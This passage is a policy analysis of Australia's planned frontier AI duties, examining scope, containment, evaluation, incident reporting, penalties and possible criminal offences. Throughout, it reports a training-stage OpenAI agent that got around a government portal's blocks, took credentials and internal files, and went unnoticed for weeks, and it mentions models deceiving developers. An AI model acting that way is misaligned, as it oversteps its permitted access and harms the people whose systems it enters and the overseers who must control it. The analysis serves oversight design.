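Reports differ on how firm the list is. The Guardian reports that the government would only consider these obligations, while Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to legislate mandatory protections. Information Age's version seems closer because Albanese did commit to a law, but the wording of each duty could still change a lot before Parliament sees it.

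### Which companies the duties would cover

The government said the duties would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". It has not given a legal definition of "frontier" or "operate", and both terms will determine which companies the law would cover.

Its working description of a frontier company, a developer of the most technologically advanced models, is relative. A company could drop out of the group because a rival released something better, although its own model would be exactly as dangerous as before. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but the obvious ones have weaknesses too:

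- Computing power: A limit on the computing used in training is fairly easy to check. But a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and get much of the large model's ability for far less computing.
- Revenue: A limit like the US$500 million a year in New York's new AI law spares small companies. It would miss a well-funded start-up that hasn't sold anything yet.
- Test results: These come closest to measuring the danger itself. But a company would have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied to it, and a model could cross the line halfway through training.

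The bill could combine these, for example by setting a default threshold for computing power and letting the regulator add particular models that fall below it.

A US company that sells chatbot subscriptions to Australians would almost certainly count as operating in Australia, even without an office there. OpenAI is an easy case because it sells ChatGPT to Australians, but other cases are harder. A developer might train its models in a Queensland data centre but sell them only overseas. It might have no Australian customers but supply a model to a Singaporean firm whose app is popular in Australia. Or it might have no connection with the country until one of its agents gets into an Australian website. If operating means having customers, the law would not apply in that last case, even if the intrusion were just like the one at the Medicare portal.

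A company could also keep its newest model out of Australia to avoid the duties. Australian businesses would then not have access to the model, but its agents could still reach Australian websites. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that Australia has not reckoned with its dependence on the United States for frontier AI and can't become self-sufficient by building its own. But the centre thinks Australia has assets that give it real bargaining power, so a developer would also lose something by staying away.

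#### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets an Australian firm download a model, change it and run it on its own computers without dealing with the developer.

It isn't clear whether that developer operates in Australia. If it does, it can meet some of the duties, such as publishing a framework, in the usual way. But it can't maintain security controls during deployment, because it no longer controls the deployment. It may never hear about an incident it would have to report, and it can't take the weights back if an evaluator later finds a dangerous flaw.

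The Australian firm might then be the only company against which the law could easily be enforced. Treating it as a frontier developer would be harsh if it had only adjusted the model to answer tax questions, but more reasonable if it had removed the safeguards and put the result on sale. The 2024 proposal raised a similar question about when a deployer's changes should make it a developer, and the government has not answered it for the November duties.

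#### Models that a company uses only internally

The government described the duties as falling on companies, which is a good starting point. If the bill does the same, the duties could apply to every model a covered company builds, including prototypes it never sells. If the bill instead applies them only to models on sale in Australia, they would not cover a case like the prototype that got into the Medicare portal.

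The phrase "all stages of development and deployment" suggests that at least the security duty would cover unreleased models. The other duties have no such phrase, so a developer could argue, for instance, that it only has to allow evaluation of models it offers to Australians.

Other countries, including the UK, have the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI, including the lack of controls on training and internal use. The report came out eight days after Albanese's announcement.

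### Security controls

A US developer that sells a chatbot in Australia might be training a more capable successor. The security duty would require the developer to protect the new model from theft and tampering, for example by limiting which staff can copy the weights.

A frontier AI company should also have to keep its model from getting out, which the industry calls containment. That could mean running test agents on a network without a live internet connection, recording what they do, and assigning someone to stop a run when an alert goes off. Ordinary security advice rarely covers containment. The Essential Eight, the cybersecurity measures in the voluntary standard, mostly protect an organisation from intruders. Even excellent defences of that kind might not have prevented OpenAI's Medicare incident, because the intruder was OpenAI's own agent.

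Containment is therefore the detail most worth adding to this duty. The government has not said whether "security controls" includes it. It also has not chosen a standard for the controls or said how often anyone would check them.

It is also unclear what the regulator would receive. The developer might send a yearly statement or an outside auditor's report, or hand over its records only when asked. The last option is cheapest for everyone, but the regulator might then learn of weak controls only from an incident notice.

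### Serious risks

To manage serious risks, the developer would work out how the new model could do great harm, test whether it can, and decide how to respond. If the tests showed that the model was very good at finding security holes in old government websites, the developer could offer it only to people who defend such websites, train it to refuse suspicious requests, or release it with a warning, and could describe any of these as managing the risk.

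Whether the warning is enough depends on details that the government hasn't settled. The duty could require the developer to follow a sensible process, which would be easier to check, or to keep the risk below some level, which would be stricter. But someone would have to set that level, and nobody can yet measure very precisely the chance of a model causing a disaster.

"Serious" also needs a definition. It might cover only large-scale harm, such as attacks on power grids or help with making weapons. A broader definition could include a popular chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice, or one that discriminates when employers use it to compare job applicants. The 2024 proposal had six principles for deciding what was high-risk, most of them about harm to people's rights, safety and access to services. The November list has no equivalent. The UK committee put defining the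 harms and acceptable risks at the top of its list of ten gaps, and Australia's drafters would do well to start there too.

The regulator would probably want the developer's risk assessment and the test results behind it. The government has not said that the regulator would get either. The regulator would learn much less from a summary, since the developer would choose what to leave out.

### Independent evaluation

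Officials told reporters on 10 November that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. This would be a large change for the institute, which had no announced power under the National AI Plan to make a company hand over a model. A legal duty to allow evaluation would put Australia ahead of the UK in this respect. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the UK's gaps, although its AI Security Institute is much better established than Australia's.

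#### What the institute could see

How much the institute could learn depends on the access that the bill gives it.

| Access | What testers could find out | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests | What the model can do once someone gets around the refusals |
| The model without its safeguards | How good it is at hacking or other dangerous tasks | How the developer secures it, and what it has done in the developer's own runs |
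| Internal records and staff | Past incidents, worrying test results and disagreements about safety | Problems that the developer has not recorded or noticed |

A duty to "allow" evaluation could mean any of these. A developer could arguably comply by giving the institute a week of access to last year's model. Access to internal records is the most intrusive kind, but it is the only one that could have revealed the Medicare incident after the fact, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of past training and evaluation runs.

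The six duties also do not specify when testing would happen. Testing after release may be too late, especially for an open-weight model. Testing before release is more useful, but it could delay a launch, and developers in a close race would resent a delay of even a few weeks. The institute would also need to know that the model exists. The 2024 proposal would have required organisations to tell the government when they trained certain very capable models, but the six duties do not include this requirement. Without it, the institute might learn about new models only from the news and then have to request access.

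After testing a model, the institute would presumably send its results to the new regulator, since the government has said that the institute will not be a regulator itself. It is less clear what would happen if the results were bad, because the six duties include no power to delay or stop a release. The UK committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps it identified, separately from model access. A body that can test a model but not stop its release has to rely on the developer to act on the results, or on penalties after something goes wrong.

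The institute is independent of the companies it would test, which matters most. But it is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which also works to attract AI investment. If the institute found a serious flaw in a model from a company about to build a large Australian data centre, the department could be torn between addressing the flaw and securing the investment. Publishing the results, or at least sending them to the regulator and the department at the same time, would help.

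#### What testing can catch

The case for testing is fairly strong. In a speech on AI safety, Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, pointed out that researchers had found worrying behaviour in AI models by deliberately looking for it, and had published the results. Charlton also argued that governments must deal with frontier risks before the evidence is complete, because if they wait for complete evidence, they may act too late.

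But Charlton also distinguished between finding a failure in testing and finding it in the real world, and the Medicare incident doesn't fit either category. It was a test in the sense that OpenAI was training and evaluating the model, but the portal was real, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the intrusion for weeks. An outside evaluator who examined the same model in a sealed environment might have learned that it was good at getting around website blocks, but not that it had already done so in Australia.

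Evaluation and containment depend on each other because a developer uses a model's test results to help decide how tightly to contain it, and can test the model safely only if the containment works.

#### Whether the institute has enough people

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, responded to the announcement by asking for clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" This is a good question, although the society, as a professional body, has an interest in rules about qualifications.

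The institute's original funding was about $7.5 million a year, mostly for research and advice. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece, proposes $100 million a year, about thirteen times as much. That could make the institute a world leader alongside the UK's, attract top researchers and let it deal directly with global developers. The piece argues that it could also bring business to Australia, because companies tend to do testing and compliance work in countries with credible oversight.

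The economic part of this argument is somewhat speculative, because frontier developers are mostly in California and may have little reason to move their testing to Canberra. The part about researchers is more convincing, because these developers compete for the same few people and can pay them far more than a government can.

The institute may not need $100 million if it has a narrower job. It could rely on British or American results for most tests and run its own where Australia has a particular interest, such as how models behave towards Australian government systems. But it would depend on other institutes having adequate access and sharing their results. The Rapid Review recommended that the institute consider what capacity it needs for technical research and evaluation, which suggests that this was unsettled when the government gave the institute its new role.

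#### Experts inside the companies

In October, the Joint Select Committee suggested that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. The November duties do not include this.

Placing an independent expert inside the company could still be a useful addition to testing. An evaluator sees a model for a few days or weeks, on terms the developer knows in advance. An expert working at the company might hear about a strange log entry the day after it appears. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, and an independent expert with a duty to report could have told Australia that week. The expert probably couldn't have reported it in June, because nobody at the company had noticed it yet.

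The practical problems are considerable. If the company pays the experts, they may come to share its views. If Australia pays them, the company has to let a foreign government's representative watch its most secret work, and the US government might object. Australia also has few people qualified to understand that work, and it would have to send some of them overseas instead of keeping them at the institute. A joint team with other countries would reduce the burden on Australia and probably have a better chance of being let in.

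The Rapid Review contains a milder version, in which PM&C recommended that the government explore secondments, staff exchanges and technical placements with frontier companies to improve engagement and the exchange of information. Someone on secondment usually works for the host and learns from it, and would be in a difficult position if they also had to report the host to a regulator. The placements could train future evaluators, but they shouldn't count as independent oversight.

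### Rapid notification of incidents

The Rapid Review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is softer than the announced duty, but "time-bound" means a deadline, whereas a company that wants more time could interpret the duty's "rapidly" loosely.

Compulsory reporting had already been proposed by September. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026), a journalist's newsletter from 18 September, linked to an ABC story with the same headline about the government's consultation on data centres and AI training. The journalist was "pleasantly surprised" that the consultation included safety arrangements for frontier models. The newsletter came out a day before the Prime Minister's office learned about the Medicare incident, so the idea of reporting probably didn't come from that incident. But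 the incident gave ministers a much better reason to act, and an example that voters could understand.

#### Incidents and near misses

The government has not defined an incident. Information Age describes a duty to report cybersecurity incidents, while the Guardian mentions incidents without specifying a type. The review's recommendation is broader than cybersecurity, covering both misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents", such as a hack involving an agent.

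The difference could be large. Lying to a developer about a test result would count as misaligned behaviour, but not as a cyber incident if the model hadn't broken into anything. But models often depart from their developers' intentions in small ways. If companies had to report every chatbot that ignored an instruction, the regulator would get thousands of notices and might miss the one about a government portal. The bill needs a test of seriousness, preferably one that companies can apply quickly.

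PM&C also recommended exploring ways to support near-miss reporting. In the Medicare incident, for example, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Reporting that attempt would have warned the government that an agent was looking for ways into its systems.

Companies may be reluctant to report embarrassing near misses to a government that can fine them. The review therefore suggested protecting these disclosures in a way "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". The existing protections, described in the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, restrict the sharing of information that a business gives to the National Cyber Security Coordinator after an incident. They are meant to make businesses more confident about asking for help. A companion bill applied a similar limit to the Australian Signals Directorate.

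For frontier AI, such a protection could conflict with the new regulator's job, because the regulator will want to know if a company's report to the coordinator shows that its containment was terrible. One solution would be to protect early warnings and near misses, but not reports that the law already requires. Otherwise a company could make a late, incomplete report and claim protection for its contents. According to Bot Mutiny, the suggested protection could also apply to people other than developers, perhaps including an employee who thinks the company is failing to report an incident.

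#### Who gets the report, and what is in it

Bot Mutiny cites Guardian Australia reporting that OpenAI's notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, and that the company used AI to help write it. The announced duty is only to notify "the Australian government", which OpenAI could argue it did. A law could easily fix the inbox problem by naming a single recipient with staff on duty at all hours.

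A useful first notice would identify the model, the systems it reached, what it did there and whether it could still be doing it. Much of this may be uncertain at first. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, which turned out to be wrong. The bill should therefore require quick first notices and later corrections, so that companies don't wait until they are sure to report.

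### How foreign deadlines would have applied to the Medicare incident

Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the new laws had they been in force, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. For the notification duty, the answer depends largely on when the notification period begins.

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give large ones 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident, and New York's also depends on when the developer knows about it. For comparison, the table also shows the deadlines that would apply if the clock started with the intrusion itself. It uses the intrusion date Albanese gave, 18 June, as reported by EconoTimes, although it was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI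 sent its email on 10 September.

| Time limit | Clock starts at the intrusion, 18 June | Clock starts at OpenAI's internal record, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Due 21 June, so 81 days late | Due 15 August, so 26 days late |
| 15 days | Due 3 July, so 69 days late | Due 27 August, so 14 days late |

OpenAI would have missed all of these dates. Its security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, but the company may have discovered it earlier, so the figures in the last column are minimums.

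Neither state's law would have helped Australia much. New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027. California's was in force, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied files from a statistics portal and hurt nobody may well fall outside all of these. Even if it did count, the law would have required OpenAI to report it only to California's emergency services office, not to the country whose website its agent had entered.

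An Australian duty would fill that gap if it defined incidents broadly enough. But even a 72-hour deadline, counted from discovery, would have produced a report in mid-August, about eight weeks after the intrusion. Australia could have learned of it in June or July only if better monitoring had detected it sooner.

Worse, a reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives careless companies an advantage over careful ones, because a company that never searches its old logs finds no incidents to report. Running the deadline from the intrusion would remove that advantage, but it would be unfair to a company that missed the intrusion despite good monitoring. A sensible compromise would be to run it from when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and to make regular monitoring part of the security duty so that companies can't avoid suspicion by not looking.

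Australia already has a 72-hour deadline for businesses to report ransomware payments, according to the Parliament of Australia. That deadline is much easier to apply because a business will almost certainly know that it has paid a ransom, whereas an AI agent can get into a website during a long research task without anyone at the company knowing.

### Published frameworks

A safety and security framework is a developer's account of which risks it tests for, what results would make it add safeguards or hold a model back, and who decides. The fifth duty would require developers to publish their frameworks and keep them up to date. The regulator would see the same document as everyone else, unless the bill also entitled it to a confidential version.

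For the largest developers, this may be the easiest duty to meet. California already requires published frameworks, and New York will from January. If Australia accepts the same document, the extra cost would be almost nothing. The benefit to Australians would also be small, except that an Australian regulator could act when a company doesn't follow its framework, without waiting for Californian officials to do so.

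The government has not said whether breaking a published promise would breach the duty. If it would, companies would have a reason to promise less. A framework that commits a developer only to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. Minimum requirements for what a framework contains would help, such as a list of risks it must cover and the specific test results that would stop a release.

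Some details should stay unpublished, because a full description of how a company secures its model weights would help a thief. But companies could use this as an excuse to leave out anything unflattering. Most of this problem would be solved if companies gave the regulator the full version and published one with the sensitive passages removed.

### Updated rules

The duty to respond to updated standards differs from the others because its content doesn't exist yet. Suppose in 2028 the government decides developers must test whether models can copy themselves to other computers. Each developer would have to add the test, and perhaps change its containment if the results were bad. It might then confirm to the regulator that it had done so.

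How burdensome this is depends on details that the bill should settle, including how long companies have to comply and whether a new rule applies to models already on sale or only to later ones. Applying it to existing models would be safer but could be impossible for open-weight models, which their developers can't withdraw. The government also hasn't said whether "standards" would mean binding rules, technical standards from outside bodies, or guidance that companies only have to take into account.

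### What carried over from the voluntary guardrails

The six duties have some precedents in the ten guardrails of 2024, but the two sets correspond only loosely, mainly because the department wrote the first version of the voluntary standard for organisations that use AI.

| Voluntary guardrail | Closest November duty | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Published frameworks | Publication carried over, but no mention of a named owner or staff training |
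| 2. Risk management | Serious risks | Carried over, but only for serious risks |
| 3. Data and security | Security controls | Security carried over and now compulsory in development; data quality and sources dropped |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Independent evaluation | Outside testing added; no explicit duty to monitor models after release |
| 5. Human control | None | Dropped |
| 6. Telling people about AI | None | Dropped |
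| 7. Challenges | None | Dropped |
| 8. Information from suppliers | Published frameworks, in part | The public gets the framework, but customers get no right to test results or known faults |
| 9. Records | None | Dropped as a separate requirement, though companies would need records to prove that they comply |
| 10. Affected people | None | Dropped |
| None | Rapid notification | Added; the voluntary standard had deployers and developers tell each other about faults, not the government |
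| None | Updated rules | Added |

"Dropped" means only that the guardrail is not among the November duties. The government's voluntary guidance still covers all of these practices, and the announcement does not withdraw it.

Some of the omissions make sense for this group of companies. A frontier developer doesn't decide who gets a home loan, so a right to challenge its decisions would do little for a refused applicant. The lender would have to provide that right, as would any employer or landlord using the same model. Leaving out notice to users also makes sense, at least when another business puts the model in its own product, but it is harder to explain when the developer sells a chatbot directly to the public.

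The gap in information for customers seems like a mistake. A lender that builds its loan system on a frontier model needs to know the model's weaknesses, and it can't learn from a general framework on catastrophic risks whether the model treats older applicants unfairly. The developer would have to test the model anyway, so passing on the relevant results would take little extra work.

Human control is the strangest omission from the six duties. A frontier developer needs someone who can stop a system at least as much as a lender does, because its agents can take hundreds of steps before anyone checks them. After the Medicare incident, OpenAI gave its staff a way to stop training runs, so it evidently thought this was worthwhile. The drafters could include human control under security controls or serious risks without adding a seventh duty. Unless they explicitly require it, a developer could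 technically comply with all six duties while nobody monitors its agents.

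## The regulator, the penalties and the steps left before a law

The planned regulator has no staff, budget or legal powers yet, because the law that would create it doesn't exist. Albanese described it as a targeted body that the AI Standards legislation would set up, according to Xinhua. "Targeted" presumably means it would deal mainly with frontier companies, unlike the economy-wide regulator the government considered in 2024.

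### What the regulator could do

Under the November plan, the AI Safety Institute would test models and the regulator would act on breaches. If the institute found that a new model was very good at breaking into old websites, the regulator might ask the developer what it had done about this, order it to do more, and seek a penalty if it refused. The government has promised only one of these powers, the power to seek penalties.

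One advantage of keeping the institute separate from the regulator is that developers may speak more openly to testers who can't fine them. But if the institute passes everything on to the regulator, developers will soon learn to be just as careful with the testers.

The bill will also have to settle how independent the regulator is. In July, the Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that the new Office of AI would have no statutory powers, and called it "a single door" in the Prime Minister's office, according to SBS. A regulator created by an Act would have such powers, but it could still be close to the government. Ministers shouldn't be able to stop it from penalising a company that is about to build a huge data centre, even if they have spent a year courting that company. A fixed term for the regulator's head would help, as would a rule that ministers must publish any instructions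 they give.

The government has not said what the regulator would cost or who would pay. The AI Safety Institute's original budget of about $7.5 million a year would be small for a body that might have to fight one of the world's richest companies in court. Australian banks already pay levies to help fund their regulators, and a levy could work well here too, since there are only a few frontier companies and most can afford it.

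Investigative powers may matter more than money. Since the evidence about the Medicare portal incident was in OpenAI's own records, the regulator would need the power to demand records and question staff, including those overseas. It couldn't easily enforce such a demand in California, but the bill could make refusal a breach in itself, with a penalty large enough to deter it.

The last problem is that regulators' responsibilities would overlap. If a frontier company's agent copied patient records from an Australian hospital, the new regulator would be interested in the company's security controls, the privacy regulator in the patients' data, and the police in a possible crime. The online safety regulator, eSafety, already deals with some harms from AI chatbots. The law firm Lander & Rogers wrote in July that the key issue for businesses would be how the government's separate reforms fit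 together. A single place to report incidents would solve part of this. The bill should also specify who leads an investigation, because otherwise each regulator may wait for another to start.

### How large a fine would need to be

In Australia, a regulator that wants a large civil penalty usually has to ask a court for it and prove a breach on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the breach is more likely than not. The government hasn't said whether it would follow this model or how large the penalties would be.

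The day after the announcement, the national security and AI expert Olivia Shen suggested in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) using the digital duty of care as a benchmark for penalties. That bill on online harms, then before Parliament, included fines of up to $109.2 million. Shen said a lower maximum for AI companies would look too lenient, while a much higher one might put off investors.

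That benchmark lasted two weeks. The government needed the Greens' votes to pass the bill in the Senate, and the Greens wanted higher penalties. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November with a maximum penalty of 5% of a company's global revenue (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*, Associated Press). The government had earlier resisted such fines for social media companies.

The difference is very large for a company like Alphabet, which owns Google and had revenue of about US$400 billion in 2025, or roughly A$600 billion at the exchange rate McGuirk used. The table compares the two Australian maximums with those under two European Union laws.

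| Maximum fine | Amount for Alphabet | Time Alphabet takes to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $109.2 million, as first proposed for the digital duty of care | A$109.2 million | About an hour and a half |
| 3% of global turnover, for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | A$18 billion | 11 days |
| 4% of global turnover, under the EU's data protection law | A$24 billion | 15 days |
| 5% of global revenue, under the digital duty of care as passed | A$30 billion | 18 days |

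A fine deters a company if breaking the rules costs more than following them. Suppose it would cost Alphabet A$200 million a year to monitor its training runs properly. If the maximum fine were A$109.2 million, it would be cheaper to skip the monitoring and pay the full fine every year. If the maximum were A$30 billion, monitoring would be cheaper as long as the company saw at least a 0.7% chance each year of paying the full fine.

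This calculation slightly understates the deterrent effect of the fixed fine, because a court could treat one failure as several breaches and penalise each, and companies also care about their reputations. It overstates the effect of the percentage, since courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum. The largest EU data protection fines have been around $2 billion, according to The Queenslander, and the companies absorbed them. For Alphabet, $2 billion is about 0.3% of a year's revenue.

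Percentages also work badly for start-ups with little or no revenue, because the fine would be tiny or zero. The two Australian maximums are equal for a company with revenue of about A$2.2 billion. Below that, the fixed amount is higher, so the AI Standards bill should probably allow whichever is greater. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the new online safety fines as "$109 million or up to 5 per cent of global revenue", which leaves it unclear which maximum applies to a small company.

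#### The risk of losing investment

Shen also warned that AI companies could abandon a small market like Australia more easily than the EU. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a company gets 2% of its revenue from Australia and 25% from the EU. A fine of 5% of its global revenue would equal two and a half years of its Australian revenue but only about ten weeks of its EU revenue, so the company would have a much stronger reason to leave Australia.

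But a company that expects to follow the rules has little reason to plan around the maximum fine. The government could also base the fine on Australian revenue alone. On the same assumptions, 5% of Alphabet's Australian revenue would be A$600 million, still more than five times the fixed maximum. The weakness is that a company that trains models in Australia and sells them elsewhere would face only a very small fine.

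Albanese has shown some sympathy for the worry about investment. He said in July that trying to legislate for every risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. But he was arguing for narrow rules, which can still carry large fines.

Pressure may also come from Washington. According to McGuirk, the US ambassador, David Brat, objected that the digital duty of care would "impose disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies". Brat was not talking about the frontier duties, but the same complaint about them seems likely because most of the companies they would cover are American.

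### Criminal penalties

The Rapid Review recommended that agencies "consider options to reform the criminal law to improve AI safety", Information Age reported, and listed two possibilities. The government has accepted that recommendation, but reports prompted by Albanese's announcement went further and said that AI companies could face criminal charges.

One option is to apply criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance". This would punish the worst breaches of the regulator's rules, even if nobody was harmed. A company that reported an incident two days late might pay a civil penalty, while one that deleted its logs to hide the incident could face prosecution. The bill would have to define "egregious", perhaps by requiring proof that the company acted deliberately or recklessly. It would also have to say whether executives could be charged. If only the company could be, a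 criminal fine might add little to a civil one besides stigma, because a company can't be imprisoned.

The other possibility is a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's AI model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Unlike existing hacking offences, which usually depend on intent, the new offence would depend on the company's precautions.

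The table applies the three elements of the suggested wording to the Medicare portal incident, although a new offence would almost certainly cover only later conduct.

| What a prosecutor would have to prove | How hard it would be in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| The company is responsible for developing the model | Easy, since OpenAI has said the model was its own |
| The model engaged in harmful conduct | Arguable, since the agent took credentials and internal files but apparently no medical records |
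| The company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm | The main dispute, since the model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products and nobody noticed the intrusion for weeks |

A prosecutor would normally have to prove each element beyond reasonable doubt. On the third element, the prosecution could argue that OpenAI later let its staff stop a training run if a model misused the internet, so this precaution was clearly possible. OpenAI could reply that few people in the industry had expected an agent to behave this way, and that improving a system doesn't prove the earlier version was unreasonable. Both arguments are decent, and a jury would need a lot of help from experts to choose between them.

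"Harmful conduct" is the vaguest part. One solution would be to count only conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Getting around a government portal's blocks and taking credentials would probably count, but giving poor tax advice would not. The drafters would also have to decide what happens when a criminal gets a model to write malware, because it is hard to say whether the harmful conduct is the model's or the criminal's.

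Responsibility for development gets harder to prove when more than one company is involved. If a developer publishes a model's weights and another firm removes the safeguards, each could blame the other.

Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since September 2024. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to benefit it, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The government could similarly make AI developers prove that they took reasonable steps. This would be practical because developers hold nearly all the evidence, but harsh while experts still disagree about which steps are reasonable. Letting companies use compliance with the regulator's standards as a defence could make it less harsh.

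Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. On 10 November, a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

### How people reacted

Unions were delighted. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) argued that the Medicare breach proved the companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. It had campaigned since 2024 for legal protections enforced by a regulator, and wanted them in place before any company trained frontier models in Australia.

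In December 2025, the union council's assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, expected the AI Safety Institute to help make sure that companies complied with Australian law, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. But the government later said that the institute would not be a regulator, leaving a gap that the November announcement filled.

The ACTU also mentioned that Qantas had announced 850 job cuts that same day as it sped up its use of AI. The frontier duties would not apply to these cuts, because Qantas is not a frontier developer and none of the six duties concerns employment, so the hardest part of the unions' campaign may still be ahead.

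Technology professionals were more cautious. Prins Ralson of the Australian Computer Society said that laws and frameworks work only when capable and trusted people put them into practice. The society's concern about who would test the models applies equally to the new regulator, which would hire from the same small group of experts as the institute and the companies.

OpenAI's support for compulsory incident reporting was an easy concession after the Medicare incident, and is weak evidence of how the company would view large fines or a criminal offence. Other companies in the industry responded mostly to the committee's final report two weeks later. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, executives from software and security companies such as Xero, Qlik and Huntress generally welcomed the report as a solid start. None of those companies builds frontier models, so stricter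 rules for the companies that do would cost them little.

The opposition's position is less clear. In July, its leader, Angus Taylor, said the Office of AI would create "more bureaucracy" and hinder Australia's adoption of AI, SBS reported. The same criticism could apply to a new regulator. Taylor also called the digital duty of care "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if the Liberals win the 2028 election. But that objection was mostly about censorship, which has little to do with whether a company secures an unreleased model. The Coalition could therefore support the AI law while still opposing the duty of care.

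A July reaction from Kimberlee Weatherall, a co-director of the University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust, and Governance, also applies to November. She was not surprised that the government had turned to legislation, and told Information Age that aspiration and voluntary standards alone "aren't doing a lot" (*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

### The committee's final report

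The Joint Select Committee's final report, delivered in late November, supports an AI Safety Regulator and notes that Albanese had already announced one, according to Dynamic Business. It also recommends a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. That committee could publicly question the regulator about cases it had dropped or never started, a useful check on a body that might be tempted to go easy on major investors.

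The committee backs data centres and the ability to train frontier models in Australia, but would place conditions on companies that train them and reserve some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also wants the Australian Signals Directorate to get early access to frontier models. Justin Allen of the security company Huntress called this smart because it would help defenders find threats before attackers exploit them, but added that the head start "only counts if it reaches the businesses being attacked".

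Conditions on training would let the government refuse or withdraw permission if a company broke them, a sanction that the November package lacks. This might be a stronger threat than a fine, because a company can't easily move a data centre after building it. But the government would be reluctant to act if that meant closing a site that employed people and for which the company had paid for new power lines.

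The committee also recommended penalties for AI companies that don't comply with a new mechanism for paying creators whose work trains their models. If the government agrees, it will have to decide whether the new regulator also enforces copyright rules. Enforcing them could distract a small organisation from safety, since payment disputes are likely to be far more common than escaped agents.

### The steps left

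The government has announced the frontier duties but still has a long way to go before a company can breach them. As of early December 2026, these steps remain:

1. Drafting: The Office of AI is designing the legislation, and the government has not published a draft of the frontier duties. The draft will have to define a frontier company and an incident, set the penalties and give the regulator its powers. The government also has more than 40 committee recommendations to consider, and it has promised only to look at options for the criminal offences, which could end up in a separate bill.
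2. Agreement with the states: National Cabinet discussed the new AI laws on 26 August, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026). The states matter most for data centres, because they control much of the planning, power and water. The frontier duties should need less help from them, since the federal Parliament can regulate foreign companies directly.
3. Introduction: The government aims to bring the bill to Parliament early in 2027. In July, CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) had the standards passing by then, which now looks optimistic for a bill that ministers were still writing in November.
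4. The House of Representatives: Labor has a majority, so the bill should pass. The House approved the digital duty of care by 97 votes to 43.
5. The Senate: No party has a majority, so the government will need the Greens, the Coalition or enough of the other senators. A Senate committee may also examine the bill first.
6. Royal assent and detailed rules: The Act will probably leave some technical standards for later. Companies won't know exactly what to do until the government or the regulator has written them.
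7. Starting date: The regulator needs time to hire people, and companies need time to prepare. The duties may therefore begin well after the Act passes, possibly in stages.

The bill is most likely to change in the Senate. The Greens recently traded their votes on the digital duty of care for a higher maximum fine and a right for users to sue technology companies themselves, according to Information Age. They could ask for both again. A right to sue would help an Australian business whose systems an AI agent had damaged, though the business would need the developer's records to prove much. The Coalition might offer its votes for smaller penalties and a lighter regulator. Albanese can therefore choose between two quite different laws, and one agreed with the Coalition would be more likely to survive a change of government.

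The digital duty of care gives a rough idea of the timing. The government released a draft in September 2026, a parliamentary committee reported on 20 November, and the bill passed five days later. That was fast, but people had been arguing about the policy for two years. The frontier duties are newer and more technical. If the government introduces the frontier bill in February or March 2027, it could plausibly pass by the middle of the year.

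The wait after that could be longer. Parliament passed the ban on social media for under-16s in November 2024, and it took effect in December 2025. With a similar gap, the frontier duties would start in mid-2028, around or after the next federal election. A new government could then change or repeal them before the regulator had brought its first case. A shorter transition would reduce that risk. It would be reasonable for at least the duty to report incidents, because the largest developers will already have to report some incidents in California and New York.

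## Albanese's argument that law must keep pace with AI

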